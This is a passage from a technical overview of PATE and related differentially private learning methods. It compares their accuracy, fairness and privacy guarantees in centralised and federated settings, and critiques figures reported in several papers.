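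In the CIFAR-10 rows, pre-training on public data raised DP-SGD's accuracy at ε = 1 from 42% to 98%. This requirement is often easier to meet than PATE's because the public images don't have to come from the same source as the private ones, though photographs gathered from the web may contain private information. A PATE developer could also start the teachers from a pre-trained model, which would reduce the data each one needs, but the 2016 and 2018 experiments did not include this.

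Small accuracy differences between private methods may come from chance or selective reporting. Bao and Bindschaedler found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 varied by 5.6 points between the best and worst of 500 runs that differed only in their random numbers. They also simulated a dishonest researcher who does ten runs, reports the best three and compares them with three ordinary runs of the same method. At ε = 1, the selected runs counted as an improvement in about 40% of 1,000 simulations under a common test, which requires the gap to exceed the spread of the results.

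When published improvements were re-tested, an extra normalisation layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point, but lowered it when combined with another published change to the network. Other improvements still worked well. Training on several altered copies of each image and mixing them raised accuracy from 71.7% to 78.5% at ε = 8, but by less than half a point at ε = 0.1.

PATE best suits developers with a lot of private data, few classes and plenty of unlabelled public examples that resemble the private ones. It also suits models that gradient descent cannot train, such as random forests, and cases where the privacy guarantee must cover all of one teacher's data. It cannot be used without suitable public data. It does not directly fit tasks whose answers are not classes, such as outlining a tumour on a scan, because the teachers have no simple answer to vote on.

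### What hundreds of teachers cost to run

Splitting the data among teachers doesn't by itself increase the total training work, because 250 teachers that each make ten passes over their own share process as many examples as one model making ten passes over all the data. The teachers can also train at the same time on separate machines without communicating.

Training takes more computation when teachers need many passes over their small shares of the data. Each Glyph teacher trained for 40,000 steps of 100 images, or about 300 passes over its 13,000 images, so the 5,000 teachers together processed about 20 billion images. Every teacher must also classify every public example, which meant 60 million predictions for the 12,000 Glyph questions.

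DP-SGD has a different drawback, slower training, because it must compute and shorten a gradient for every example. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, one pass over the data can take 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training, although newer techniques come close to ordinary speed.

### Rare classes and minority groups

Average accuracy can hide a serious loss for a small group. If 5% of patients belong to a group for which accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the overall average falls by only 1.5 points.

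Splitting the data among teachers makes PATE's threshold check more likely to reject images of rare classes. Suppose a dataset has 200 examples of a rare disease and the developer divides it at random among 250 teachers. About 45% of the teachers would get no example of the disease, so they could never vote for it, and most of the others would have only one or two. The check would then tend to reject images that show the disease.

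Noise can also affect some groups more than others, even when every teacher has seen examples from all of them. It rarely changes the label when the vote is lopsided, but often does when the vote is close. If one group's images usually produce lopsided votes and another's usually produce close ones, the second group gets nearly all the wrong labels.

Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, showed that PATE can create such gaps in accuracy between groups and between individuals. Tran and Fioretto (2023) extended the analysis in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) identifies ensemble size and the confidence of the teachers' votes as the key factors in this work. Larger ensembles give more consistent labels under the same noise,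 but a developer who adds teachers to protect a minority group should still check that each teacher has enough examples of it.

DP-SGD appears to be worse than PATE for classes with few examples. *DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy?* (Uniyal et al., 2021) compared the two methods on versions of MNIST and SVHN in which some classes had few examples. Both methods lowered accuracy more for those classes than for the others, but the effect was much less severe with PATE.

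The evidence from synthetic data is more mixed. *DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on GANs?* (2021) compared digit generators trained on unbalanced MNIST data. PATE-GAN distorted the sizes and accuracy of the classes much less than a generator trained with DP-SGD. However, stronger privacy made PATE-GAN's classes more unequal in size, while the DP-SGD generator's became more equal. Part of PATE-GAN's advantage may come from weaker privacy, because Ganev and colleagues found privacy leaks in its public implementations.

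The Glyph experiment was a milder test of rare classes than it seems, because before training Papernot and colleagues removed symbols with very few images, almost all of them mislabeled, and merged symbols that even people could not tell apart. A hospital could not remove a rare disease from its data in the same way.

### Voting without splitting the data

*Private kNN* (Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoids the accuracy loss from splitting the private data among teachers by letting the private records vote directly. For each public example, the method finds the k most similar private records, and each votes for its own label. As in PATE, the developer adds noise to the vote counts and releases the label with the highest noisy count.

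If one private record changes, one neighbour may drop out and another take its place, so at most one vote moves between classes. The noise therefore hides a change of one vote, as in PATE, but no teacher has to learn from a tiny share of the data. The method can also search a new random sample of the private records for each question. A record that is absent from most samples cannot affect most labels, which lowers ε further.

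Zhu and colleagues tested Private-kNN on recognising facial attributes and finding the same person in different photographs. They report accuracy equal to or better than PATE's with more than 90% less privacy loss. Bao and Bindschaedler's overview of published CIFAR-10 results lists Private-kNN at 70.8% accuracy with ε = 2.92, close to the 68% to 69% of DP-SGD methods trained from scratch at ε = 3. Unlike those methods, Private-kNN also used unlabelled CIFAR-10 images as public data.

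Private-kNN depends on a good measure of similarity. Comparing raw pixels would match photographs by background colour, so the developer needs a network that turns images into useful features, which Private-kNN improves over several rounds. It also lacks PATE's ability to limit one person to one vote. Someone with 50 similar photographs in the data could supply many of the votes on one question, whereas PATE can assign all 50 to one teacher, which has only one vote.

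### Different privacy budgets for different people

Ordinary PATE gives every record the same ε, which must be low enough for the person who wants the most protection. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) lets each record have its own privacy budget and proposes two ways to use the larger budgets.

In upsampling, the developer gives copies of a record with a larger privacy budget to several teachers. A record that u teachers share can change u votes, so its worst-case Rényi privacy loss per label is u²·α/σ² instead of α/σ². In weighting, each teacher trains only on records with the same budget, and teachers whose records have larger budgets get votes that count for more. For example, half of 250 teachers might have votes worth 0.5 and the other half votes worth 1.5. Each label then adds nine times as much Rényi privacy loss for records held by the teachers with heavier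 votes. Labelling stops when any record's budget runs out, so the developer sets the weights to make all the budgets last about equally long.

Mühl and colleagues tested a population in which 34% of records had a budget of ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Ordinary PATE had to use ε = 1 for everyone.

| Dataset | Labels, ordinary PATE | Labels, upsampling | Labels, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
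| MNIST | 365 | 1,333 | 1,312 |
| SVHN | 90 | 394 | 409 |

The benefit was in the number of labels. Label accuracy on MNIST was nearly the same for all three methods, at 97.2% to 97.4%. On SVHN it was between 64% and 67%, far below the 87.79% of the 2016 ensemble, probably mainly because these teachers shared about 63,000 training images instead of roughly 600,000.

*Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) compares PATE and DP-SGD when each uses individual privacy budgets. With the same mix of budgets, DP-SGD reached 74.25% accuracy on SVHN, against 64.33% and 66.40% for the two PATE methods, but was about one point less accurate than PATE on MNIST. The paper attributes the SVHN result to splitting the training data among teachers, which leaves each one too little data for a harder task.

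That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has two problems. The PATE figures are identical to those Mühl and colleagues describe as the accuracy of the teachers' votes, so they may not measure a trained student. The DP-SGD model was also first trained without noise on PATE's public images. If it used their true labels, it began with information that a PATE student can get only by using some of its privacy budget.

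Individual budgets also require informed consent. Mühl and colleagues argue that people should choose a privacy level such as "high" or "low" after being told the risks, and that a regulator or ethics committee should set the ε for each level so that even the lowest protects people.

### Medical data

In their 2016 test on diabetic patients' hospital records, Papernot and colleagues trained 250 random forests on about 136 records each. The student predicted returns within 30 days with 93.94% accuracy at ε = 1.44, slightly above the non-private model's 93.81%.

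This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper describes the data as 46,806 records balanced between the two outcomes. But the public dataset contains only about 11,400 hospital stays followed by a return within 30 days, so a balanced set without repeats could have at most about 22,700 records. If records were repeated, copies of one record could have reached several teachers, and each record would no longer be guaranteed to affect only one vote. If the data were instead dominated by one outcome, a model that always predicted that outcome could score very well. The near-unanimous votes implied by ε = 1.44 would fit this second explanation.

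*Advancements in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy for Medical Data Analysis* (Anusuya, Karthika Renuka and colleagues, 2025) applied PATE with Laplace noise to lung CT scans of COVID-19 patients. Accuracy fell 13 points, from 85% with the least noise to 72% with the most, which is far more than the 2016 student models lost on digits. The abstract gives accuracy by noise level instead of by ε, so these results can't be used to judge whether PATE did better or worse than DP-SGD would have.

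Most medical work uses DP-SGD. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies published up to March 2025. It explains PATE in detail, but its tables list 29 studies that used DP-SGD and none that used PATE. Small datasets are a likely reason. A hospital with 2,500 labelled scans could give 250 teachers only ten each, and few hospitals have public scans that closely resemble their own patients' scans.

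The review's figures for DP-SGD are a benchmark for a PATE student. For the X-rays and CT scans, the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it.

| Data | Measure | Without privacy | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) |
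| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8.0) | 92.0% (ε = 0.5) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

Pre-training made much of this accuracy possible. In one of the X-ray studies, models trained from scratch with DP-SGD failed to learn useful features, while pre-trained ones stayed accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that only a handful of the 74 studies checked whether privacy noise affected some patients more than others. In the speech recordings, the accuracy lost depended on the patient's age.

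## FL-PATE puts the noise in the teachers' training

PATE needs many participants who each have enough data to train an accurate teacher. According to the survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), this makes it a poor fit for federated learning, where clients often hold very unequal amounts of data. A phone with twenty photographs, for example, would train a nearly useless teacher, and it can't get more data from other clients. FL-PATE deals with this problem by having groups of clients train each teacher together.

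### From groups of clients to a released student

Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, presented the framework in *FL-PATE* (2021). It works as follows:

1. The clients form groups.
2. Each group trains one teacher by federated learning, with a "modified" form of client-level differential privacy that protects each client during this training.
3. The teachers classify public examples, and the developer combines their outputs into labels.
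4. A student model learns from the labelled public examples, and the developer releases it for anyone to use.

PATE adds noise in step 3, while FL-PATE adds it in step 2. In *FREDY*, Anastasakis, Velivassaki and colleagues (2023) describe FL-PATE's noise as Gaussian and write that FL-PATE uses PATE only to transfer knowledge, without its privacy protection. This matches the FL-PATE abstract, which attributes each participant's privacy to the mechanism used in the teachers' training. Anastasakis, Velivassaki and colleagues' own system adds the noise to the votes, as PATE does.

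The systematic review *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), which lists FL-PATE under the name Pan, describes step 2 differently, with each client as its own teacher. FL-PATE's abstract is the better authority on the design, and it puts the clients in groups.

### One round of a teacher's training

Client-level privacy has to hide everything one client contributes. The review describes the usual method for federated learning, which Geyer and others introduced in 2017. Each round starts like federated averaging, with each of the m clients in a group computing its update, the change in the weights. The client or the server shortens any update longer than a limit C to length C. The server then sums the updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, divides by m, and adds the result to the teacher's weights.

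In symbols,

w_new = w + (1/m) · [ Σ Δ_k / max(1, ‖Δ_k‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

where Δ_k is client k's update and ‖Δ_k‖ is its length. DP-SGD does the same with the gradient of a single example. Here the unit is a whole client, so a client with 10,000 records can move the sum by at most C, the same as a client with ten.

A small C cuts away useful parts of the updates, and a large C requires more noise. Andrew and others chose C by privately estimating the median length of the updates, and the review reports that this worked well across a range of tasks.

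FL-PATE needs noise during training because a group trains each teacher together. In PATE, a single party trains each teacher, and nobody else needs to see it. In FL-PATE, every member of a group receives the teacher's weights in every round and could search them for traces of the other members' data. Adding noise only to the final votes would be too late, because the members would already have the unprotected weights. *Little is Enough* (2023) similarly criticizes PATE for adding noise to the combined labels without protecting the data that each teacher uses in training.

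In the procedure above, the server receives each client's update before it adds the noise, so the guarantee does not protect against the server. The review therefore describes FL-PATE as a method with a trusted server.

Federations can avoid having to trust the server if each client adds part of the noise and encrypts its update so that the server can read only the sum. With σ = 6 and ten clients, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 6C/√10, about 1.9C, and the sum has the full 6C. If the encryption failed, a client's own noise would protect its update only weakly. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) has each client add enough noise to protect its own update, then split the result into random-looking shares for several servers. Nobody can reconstruct the update without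 all the shares. The FL-PATE abstract mentions neither method.

### Labels no longer add to ε

If a teacher's training satisfies differential privacy, any later use of the teacher, including labelling public examples, is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. This is why the FL-PATE abstract describes the privacy loss as fixed.

With 250 teachers, σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, PATE's worst-case ε rises from 6.0 for 1,000 labels to about 23 for 10,000. FL-PATE's ε does not depend on the number of labels.

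The developer can then label all the public data, including the examples on which the teachers disagree, and no longer has to hide the vote counts. The student can also learn from the teachers' probabilities for every class, which Papernot and colleagues rejected for PATE because of the extra privacy loss. The ε is also safe to publish, because it depends on the noise and the number of rounds and not on how the teachers voted.

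In exchange, ε grows with every training round. In Wei and colleagues' example, 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of about 24 under the advanced composition theorem, with an added δ of 10⁻⁴. A group therefore has to fix the number of rounds in advance or stop when its privacy budget runs out, even if the teacher is still improving. Wei and colleagues suggest that a federation could use more of the budget in early rounds, when gradients tend to be larger.

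FL-PATE also restricts the choice of teacher models, which PATE leaves open. Each group averages its members' updates and limits their length, so its members must all train the same architecture, and that architecture must work with averaging.

If the noise covers all of a teacher's weights, the developer could publish the teachers, which PATE never allows. The student would then be useful mainly because running one model is easier than running ten. If the noise covers only some of the weights, the teachers have to stay secret.

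### Smaller groups get noisier teachers

A client's data can affect only the teachers it helps train. If each client belongs to only one group, the ε of the whole system is the largest ε among the groups, not their sum. A client that joined three groups would have three times the Rényi privacy loss, which would raise an ε of 5 to about 9.5 at δ = 10⁻³.

The grouping of clients must not depend on private data either. If the organiser grouped clients with similar data, one client's records could change which group another client joins, and so affect several teachers.

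The noise in each round has to hide any one client's contribution, so the amount added to the sum is the same for a group of 10 as for a group of 100. The server then divides the sum by the number of clients, which leaves ten times as much noise in the smaller group's average.

According to Anastasakis and colleagues, FL-PATE reduces the effect on accuracy by adding noise only to the last fully connected layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. That layer converts 512 features of the image into a score for each class. With ten classes, it contains 5,130 of the network's roughly 11.2 million weights.

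The next table shows the typical length of the noise in one round's average update, as a multiple of C. It assumes that 100 clients all take part in each of 50 rounds, with ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻³, which requires σ of about 6.1.

| Groups | Clients per group | Noise on the last layer only | Noise on every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.4 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 8.7 | 410 |
| 5 | 20 | 22 | 1,000 |
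| 10 | 10 | 44 | 2,000 |

The average update has a length of at most 1 on this scale, so the noise is longer in every case. But the noise partly cancels over the rounds. After 50 rounds, it has grown about sevenfold, while updates that all point the same way would have grown 50-fold. For one group of 100 with noise on the last layer, the noise is then about 31 and the signal at most 50. For ten groups of ten, the noise is about 310 and the signal is still at most 50.

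Combining the teachers' outputs recovers some of this loss, because each group's noise is independent. But even a perfect average of the ten teachers would have about 3.2 (√10) times as much noise as one teacher trained by all 100 clients.

A larger ensemble lets PATE add more noise to the votes, but FL-PATE adds no noise there, so splitting a fixed number of clients into more groups only makes each teacher worse. Several groups might still be better than one if the clients' data differ so much that a single model fits them badly.

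### What noise on the last layer protects

The noise on the last layer gives a privacy guarantee for the whole teacher only if the other layers contain nothing private. Suppose each group also trains the earlier layers on its members' data and averages them without noise. If training is deterministic and adding one client changes the average, an outcome that was impossible without that client becomes certain with it, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1. Real training has some randomness, such as the order of the examples, but it isn't calibrated to hide a client.

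The noise in the last layer would not give the labels an ε, even though every prediction passes through that layer. Post-processing covers only calculations that do not go back to the private data, and here the features that enter the last layer come from weights fitted to that data. Changing one client could change the features of every public image, and the limit C on the last layer's update does not restrict that change. The noise would still make the labels harder for an attacker to interpret.

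One sound design is to train the earlier layers on public data and freeze them, so that the private data can affect the teacher only through the last layer, where the noise is added. The review includes a similar method, FedAUXfdp, in which clients train a logistic regression classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor and add Gaussian noise to the classifier's weights. A design like this needs noise on only 5,130 weights instead of 11.2 million.

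Xu and others, also covered in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, did the reverse, keeping the last layer on each client's device and sharing the other layers with noise. They did this because the last layer grows with the number of classes, and a larger layer means more noise. If FL-PATE's clients kept their earlier layers on their own devices, the other members of the group could not inspect those layers, but the predictions that label the public data would still depend on them.

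Neither published description of FL-PATE makes clear which design it uses. The abstract does not explain how the client-level mechanism is "modified". Anastasakis and colleagues do not state whether the earlier layers were frozen, and in another passage they describe the noise as on the collective model's weights, which could mean all of them. If the earlier layers were trained on private data without noise, the proven guarantee would cover less than 0.05% of each teacher's weights, and FL-PATE would lose the advantages of free labels and a publishable ε.

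### What FL-PATE claims

According to the review, FL-PATE's experiments covered image classification with a ResNet-18, 100 clients, Rényi accounting and ε between 0.95 and 9.03. The review gives no δ, and an ε for Gaussian noise is incomplete without one. The usual advice to keep δ far below 1/N is hard to meet here, because the protected unit is a client and N is only 100. If δ was 0.01, for instance, the same noise would give ε of about 1.5 to 12.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, assuming every client took part in every round.

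Even without that problem, the range of ε covers both strong protection and almost none. If an attacker initially thinks a client is equally likely to have taken part or not, then, ignoring δ, the attacker's confidence could rise to at most 72% at ε = 0.95 and at most 99.99% at ε = 9.03.

The abstract describes the accuracy and robustness of both the teachers and the student as excellent but gives no figures. The review has no accuracy figures either, so it is unclear how much accuracy the teachers lose at the lower end of the ε range, where ε is most meaningful. PATE's published results can't answer this, because most of their ε values are record-level and depend on the votes.

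*FL-PATE* cites both membership inference and model inversion as reasons that federated learning needs more protection, but its abstract claims protection only against membership inference. That protection follows from client-level differential privacy, provided that the noise covers everything the attacker sees and ε is small. Protection against inversion would need a separate argument, since inversion does not always depend on who took part.

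## Federated methods that put the noise on the clients' votes

FL-PATE has to hide each client's influence on thousands or millions of weights, because its clients train the teachers together. If each client trains a teacher alone, only its votes on public examples leave the client, and the noise has to hide one vote per example. But in PATE the developer sees every vote before adding the noise, and a federation often has nobody all the clients would trust to see their votes.

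### AE-DPFL: each client adds a share of the noise

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Voting-Based Approaches for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposed AE-DPFL, which makes every client a teacher and needs no trusted developer:

1. Each of the N clients trains a model on its own data, without noise, and never shares it.
2. For each public example, the client writes its vote as a list with a 1 for the class it chooses and a 0 for every other class.
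3. The client adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/N to every entry.
4. A secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic protocol that calculates a result without showing anyone the inputs, adds up the lists and reveals only the class with the highest total.
5. The server trains the global model on the labelled public examples.

The variances of independent noise add up, so the totals have noise with standard deviation σ. With 200 clients and σ = 25, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.8. If an attacker could read the clients' separate lists for 500 examples, the privacy guarantee would be only an ε of about 127 at δ = 10⁻³, so the protection depends on the cryptography that hides those lists. It also depends on the other clients keeping their noise secret. If half of them revealed it to the attacker, only the other half's noise would still protect anyone.

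Removing a client from the federation removes one vote, which changes one count by 1. Each label therefore has a Rényi cost of α/(2σ²) at order α, and Q labels cost

Qα/(2σ²)

For 500 labels at σ = 25, the Rényi privacy bound at order α is 0.4α. At δ = 10⁻³, the simple conversion gives ε = 0.4α + 6.9/(α − 1), which has a minimum of about 3.7 near α = 5.2. Zhu and colleagues report 3.6, and the improved conversion from 2019 would give about 3.1. If half the clients revealed their noise, ε under the simple conversion would rise from about 3.7 to 5.5. A δ of 10⁻³ is fairly large for 200 clients, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the same noise gives an ε of about 4.7.

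Zhu and colleagues call it surprising that the privacy loss for one record, Qα/σ², is twice that for a whole client. The losses differ because they use different neighbouring datasets. The client-level calculation compares a federation with and without a client. The record-level calculation keeps the client and changes its data, which can move its vote from one class to another and so change two counts. Comparing a client with a substitute client would also give a loss of Qα/σ², or an ε of 5.5 in the example.

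AE-DPFL cannot use PATE's threshold check, which withholds a label when the teachers disagree, because nobody in AE-DPFL sees the exact vote counts. Zhu and colleagues also give up the reduction in privacy loss that comes from using a random sample of the data for each question. That reduction requires that the attacker not know who took part, and in federated learning the attacker may be watching the network or may be one of the clients. Without either technique, AE-DPFL labels contested examples too, at the full worst-case privacy loss.

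Agreement can still lower the ε that the server calculates afterwards, because only the winner becomes public. Zhu and colleagues report that it lowered ε from 3.6 to 2.7 in one experiment, but their printed formula contains an error. The proof requires the square root of the probability of a wrong winner, while the formula takes the root of only one of its two factors. The corrected formula gives no reduction for 500 labels at σ = 25, even if all 200 clients agree on every image. The sharper estimate of that probability in the 2018 PATE paper would give a reduction, so the 2.7 is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

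### How AE-DPFL compares with noisy averaging

The baseline in these experiments is DP-FedAvg, which trains a model with noisy federated averaging, much as FL-PATE trains its teachers. All ε values in the table are client-level, with δ = 10⁻³.

| Task | Clients | FedAvg, no privacy | DP-FedAvg | AE-DPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from several sources | 200 | 87.6% | 76.3% (ε = 3.7) | 83.8% (ε = 3.6) |
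| Face attributes | 300 | 84.9% | 83.2% (ε = 4.0) | 85.0% (ε = 4.0) |
| MNIST, six digits per client | 100 | 97.8% | 84.2% (ε = 4.3) | 95.1% (ε = 4.3) |

In the first task, 140 clients had 3,000 house-number photographs each and 60 clients had 1,000 MNIST digits each. The public and test images were scanned digits from a third dataset, USPS. AE-DPFL's final model could therefore learn from images like those in the test, while DP-FedAvg's was trained on none. To make the comparison fairer, Zhu and colleagues also let the clients train on the unlabelled USPS images using domain adaptation, a technique that makes a model treat both kinds of image alike. This raised AE-DPFL to 92.5% at ε = 2.8, above the non-private model, but lowered DP-FedAvg to 71.2%. They suggest that averaging separately adapted models may not work.

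For each digit in the MNIST task, about 40 of the 100 clients had never seen that digit and so could not vote for it. The labels were still good enough for 95.1% accuracy, but the vote margins were narrower, so agreement among clients did not lower ε.

The advantage of voting depends on the number of clients. At ε = 5 on MNIST, with 600 images per client, DP-FedAvg gradually caught up with voting as the number of clients rose from 50 to 800. Voting also requires each client to train a usable model alone, and both methods failed when clients had fewer than 50 images each. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* raised the same objection to using PATE on phones.

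### kNN-DPFL for hospitals

For federations with few clients, Zhu and colleagues propose kNN-DPFL, a federated form of Private-kNN that protects individual records. Each client uses a network trained on public images to find the k records most similar to the public example, searching only its own data. Its vote is the fraction of those neighbours in each class, so changing one record moves at most 1/k of a vote. The client then adds a share of the noise to its vote.

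Zhu and colleagues give the record-level privacy loss as Qα/(kσ²). This is a valid upper bound, but it is higher than necessary. Moving 1/k of a vote between two classes changes the vote totals by a Euclidean distance of √2/k, which gives a privacy loss of Qα/(k²σ²).

The experiments seem to have used a different scale, though. With five clients, the fractions for any class add up to at most five, which is too small to stand out from the reported noise of σ = 35. The clients probably sent raw neighbour counts instead. In that case one record can shift one full vote, and the privacy loss per record is the same as in PATE, but a whole client can shift k votes and gets much less protection.

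kNN-DPFL gave good results for so few clients on a small set of office-object photographs from four sources. With three sources as clients and webcam pictures as the public data, it reached 75.4% accuracy at ε = 3.9. DP-FedSGD, in which each client trains with noisy gradients, reached 32.6% at ε = 4.1 and needed ε = 12.4 to match kNN-DPFL. A larger pre-trained network raised kNN-DPFL's accuracy to 86.3% but lowered DP-FedSGD's to 25.8%, because DP-FedSGD adds more noise in total when there are more weights. On a harder dataset with five clients, kNN-DPFL reached only 55.8% on clip art at ε = 4.4, against 81.8% for federated averaging without privacy.

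### FedKT: a single round of communication

Li, He and Song (2020), in *Practical One-Shot Federated Learning for Cross-Silo Setting*, designed FedKT for organisations that want to hand over a model once, for example to sell it, rather than take part in many rounds. It applies PATE twice. Each party splits its data among several teachers, has them vote on public examples, and trains a student on the result. The party does this for s different splits of its data and sends the s students to the server. The server then uses all the parties' students as teachers, has them vote on the public examples, and trains the final model on the result.

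The server counts a party's votes only if all its students agree, so a party effectively has one vote with weight s. Where the noise goes decides what it protects:

- If the server adds Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to the final vote, the guarantee is client-level (FedKT calls it party-level). A party can move s votes from one class to another, so each label costs at most 2sγ. The server must be trustworthy, because it receives students trained without noise.
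- If each party adds the noise to its own teachers' votes, the guarantee is record-level and holds against the server too. Everything the server does afterwards is post-processing. Since a record belongs to only one party, the ε of the final model is the largest ε of any party, not the sum.

In the second version, each party needs enough teachers of its own to keep the noise from changing the result of their vote. At γ = 0.04, which Li and colleagues used for the Adult census data, noise would reverse a unanimous vote of five teachers about 45% of the time. Li and colleagues use five teachers by default without privacy, and they advise tuning the number when the parties add noise.

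Without privacy protection, FedKT did much better than federated averaging after a single round, with 90.5% against 62.8% on MNIST and 83.2% against 26.8% on SVHN. The private results are weaker. On the Adult data, the version with noise at the server reached 76.8% at ε = 2.56 and 80.2% at ε = 4.73, compared with 82.2% without noise. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income would be almost as accurate as the student model at ε = 2.56. That student learned from only about 20 labels, and the one at ε = 4.73 from about 40. The ε values also depend on the votes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing these values could leak information.

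One-round methods often have no formal privacy guarantee. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that two well-known ones, DENSE and Co-Boosting, support their privacy claims only with membership inference tests.

### CaPC: votes on encrypted questions

*CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud et al., 2021) dropped both the shared student and the public data. For example, a hospital that is unsure about a scan encrypts it and sends it to the other hospitals, which run their models on it without being able to read it. The protocol splits each vote into two random-looking parts, one for the hospital that asked and one for a third party called the privacy guardian. The guardian sums its parts and adds the noise. A second protocol combines this sum with the asking hospital's sum and gives that hospital only the winning class, which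 it uses to train its own model.

Each answering hospital still has one vote per question, so PATE's privacy analysis applies to the labels. The resulting guarantee protects the answering hospitals from the hospital that asks. The guardian learns nothing about the votes, but it must follow the protocol and not collude with anyone. If several hospitals collude, ε grows in proportion to their number.

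Three of 250 parties requested labels for images of house numbers until each had used up a privacy budget of ε = 2, which allowed about 550 labels per party. Their accuracy rose by 1.92 percentage points on average, or 2.64 points when the parties used different kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 4.09 points with 50 parties and noise of σ = 7, but the budget was ε = 20, which gives almost no privacy guarantee.

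The number of parties matters as much here as in PATE. With 150 parties, the gain on house numbers was 0.62 points at ε = 3.50, and with 400 it was 3.87 points at ε = 1.91. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that a small federation could create more voters if each hospital split its data among several models. This would allow more noise, but the protection would cover individual records, not whole hospitals, since one hospital could move several votes. Running a model on encrypted inputs also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as running it normally.

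### FREDY: teachers that share weights before they vote

AE-DPFL, FedKT and CaPC keep the clients' training separate. In FREDY, which Anastasakis and colleagues proposed as an alternative to FL-PATE, the clients act as teachers and first train together for ten rounds of federated averaging. In the last round, they vote on the public images instead of uploading their weights. The server adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and trains a student on the winning classes.

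With 25 teachers and noise of scale 5 (γ = 0.2), the student reached 75.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.2% on MNIST. A model trained on the same public images with their true labels reached 79% and 99.2%. Noise reduced accuracy more when there were fewer teachers. With noise of scale 10 (γ = 0.1) on CIFAR-10, the student reached almost 70% with 25 teachers, about 60% with 15 and about 25% with 5.

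Anastasakis and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack that used only the models' predictions. The attack did well against the baseline CIFAR-10 model, but every measure of its success fell by about 25%, to the level of random guessing, against a student trained on 2,000 labels at γ = 0.2.

This is weak evidence that the noise protects the teachers' data. The baseline learned from the student's public images, not the teachers' private ones, so an attack that beats chance on it must be detecting public images. If the attack on the student looked for the same images, it measured leakage of public data. The reported scores are also only averages, which don't show how many members the attack found at a low false-positive rate.

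### Why the teachers have to be independent

PATE's privacy proof assumes that changing one record changes at most one vote. FREDY's clients hold separate data, as PATE's teachers do, but they exchange what they have learned from it, so one record could affect several votes.

If one record at client 1 changes, that client's weights change in the first round, so the average changes and all 25 teachers start the second round from different weights. By the tenth round, any of their votes could be different. For most records the effect is surely tiny, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case, in which all 25 votes move from one class to another. If v votes can move, the proven bound on privacy loss with Laplace noise is 2vγ per label. With 25 votes at γ = 0.2, that is 10, compared with 0.4 for independent teachers.

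The clients also upload their weights without noise in the first nine rounds, and the noise on the votes does not protect those uploads.

Anastasakis and colleagues report no total ε. Even if the teachers were independent, 2,000 labels at γ = 0.2 would give an ε of roughly 400 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by advanced composition, and about 246 by the tighter moments bound. With 25 votes and noise of scale 5, the upper bound on the chance of a wrong winner is about 11% even when the vote is unanimous. The data-dependent bound on ε would therefore still be about 215 if the teachers agreed on every image. The student may leak far less than these upper bounds allow, but FREDY has no meaningful guarantee.

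A federation could fix this design by adding noise to every average that the clients exchange, but that would essentially be FL-PATE and would make the noise on the votes unnecessary. If the clients instead start from a model trained on public data and never exchange weights, PATE's argument holds and only the votes need noise.

### Clients with unlike data

Sharing vote weights is appealing because clients' data differ. PATE's developer can split the data among teachers at random, but a federation has to accept the data each client has. Teachers trained at two hospitals with different patients may disagree about the same scan. *Adaptive Distillation for Decentralized Learning from Heterogeneous Clients* (2020) criticised PATE for counting every teacher's vote equally on every example in such cases, whatever data the teacher was trained on.

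In *Preserving privacy with PATE for heterogeneous data*, Dodwadmath and Stich trained ten teachers on MNIST. When they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the teachers, each teacher saw only one or two digits. The teachers never agreed, and the student did no better than guessing.

Their remedy brings the teachers closer together during training. After each round, a server averages the teachers' weights, and every teacher starts the next round from the average. Each teacher also corrects its own steps:

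w_i ← w_i − η · (g_i − c_i + c)

Here g_i is the teacher's gradient on its own data, c_i estimates the direction in which those data usually move the model, c is the average of the c_i over all teachers, and η is the step size. Subtracting c_i and adding c replaces the teacher's usual direction with the average one.

The table shows the students' accuracy after 1,000 labels at γ = 0.5, a Laplace noise scale of only 2.

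| Share of each teacher's data drawn at random | Separate teachers | Averaged and corrected teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 71.0% |
| 1% | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| 100% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

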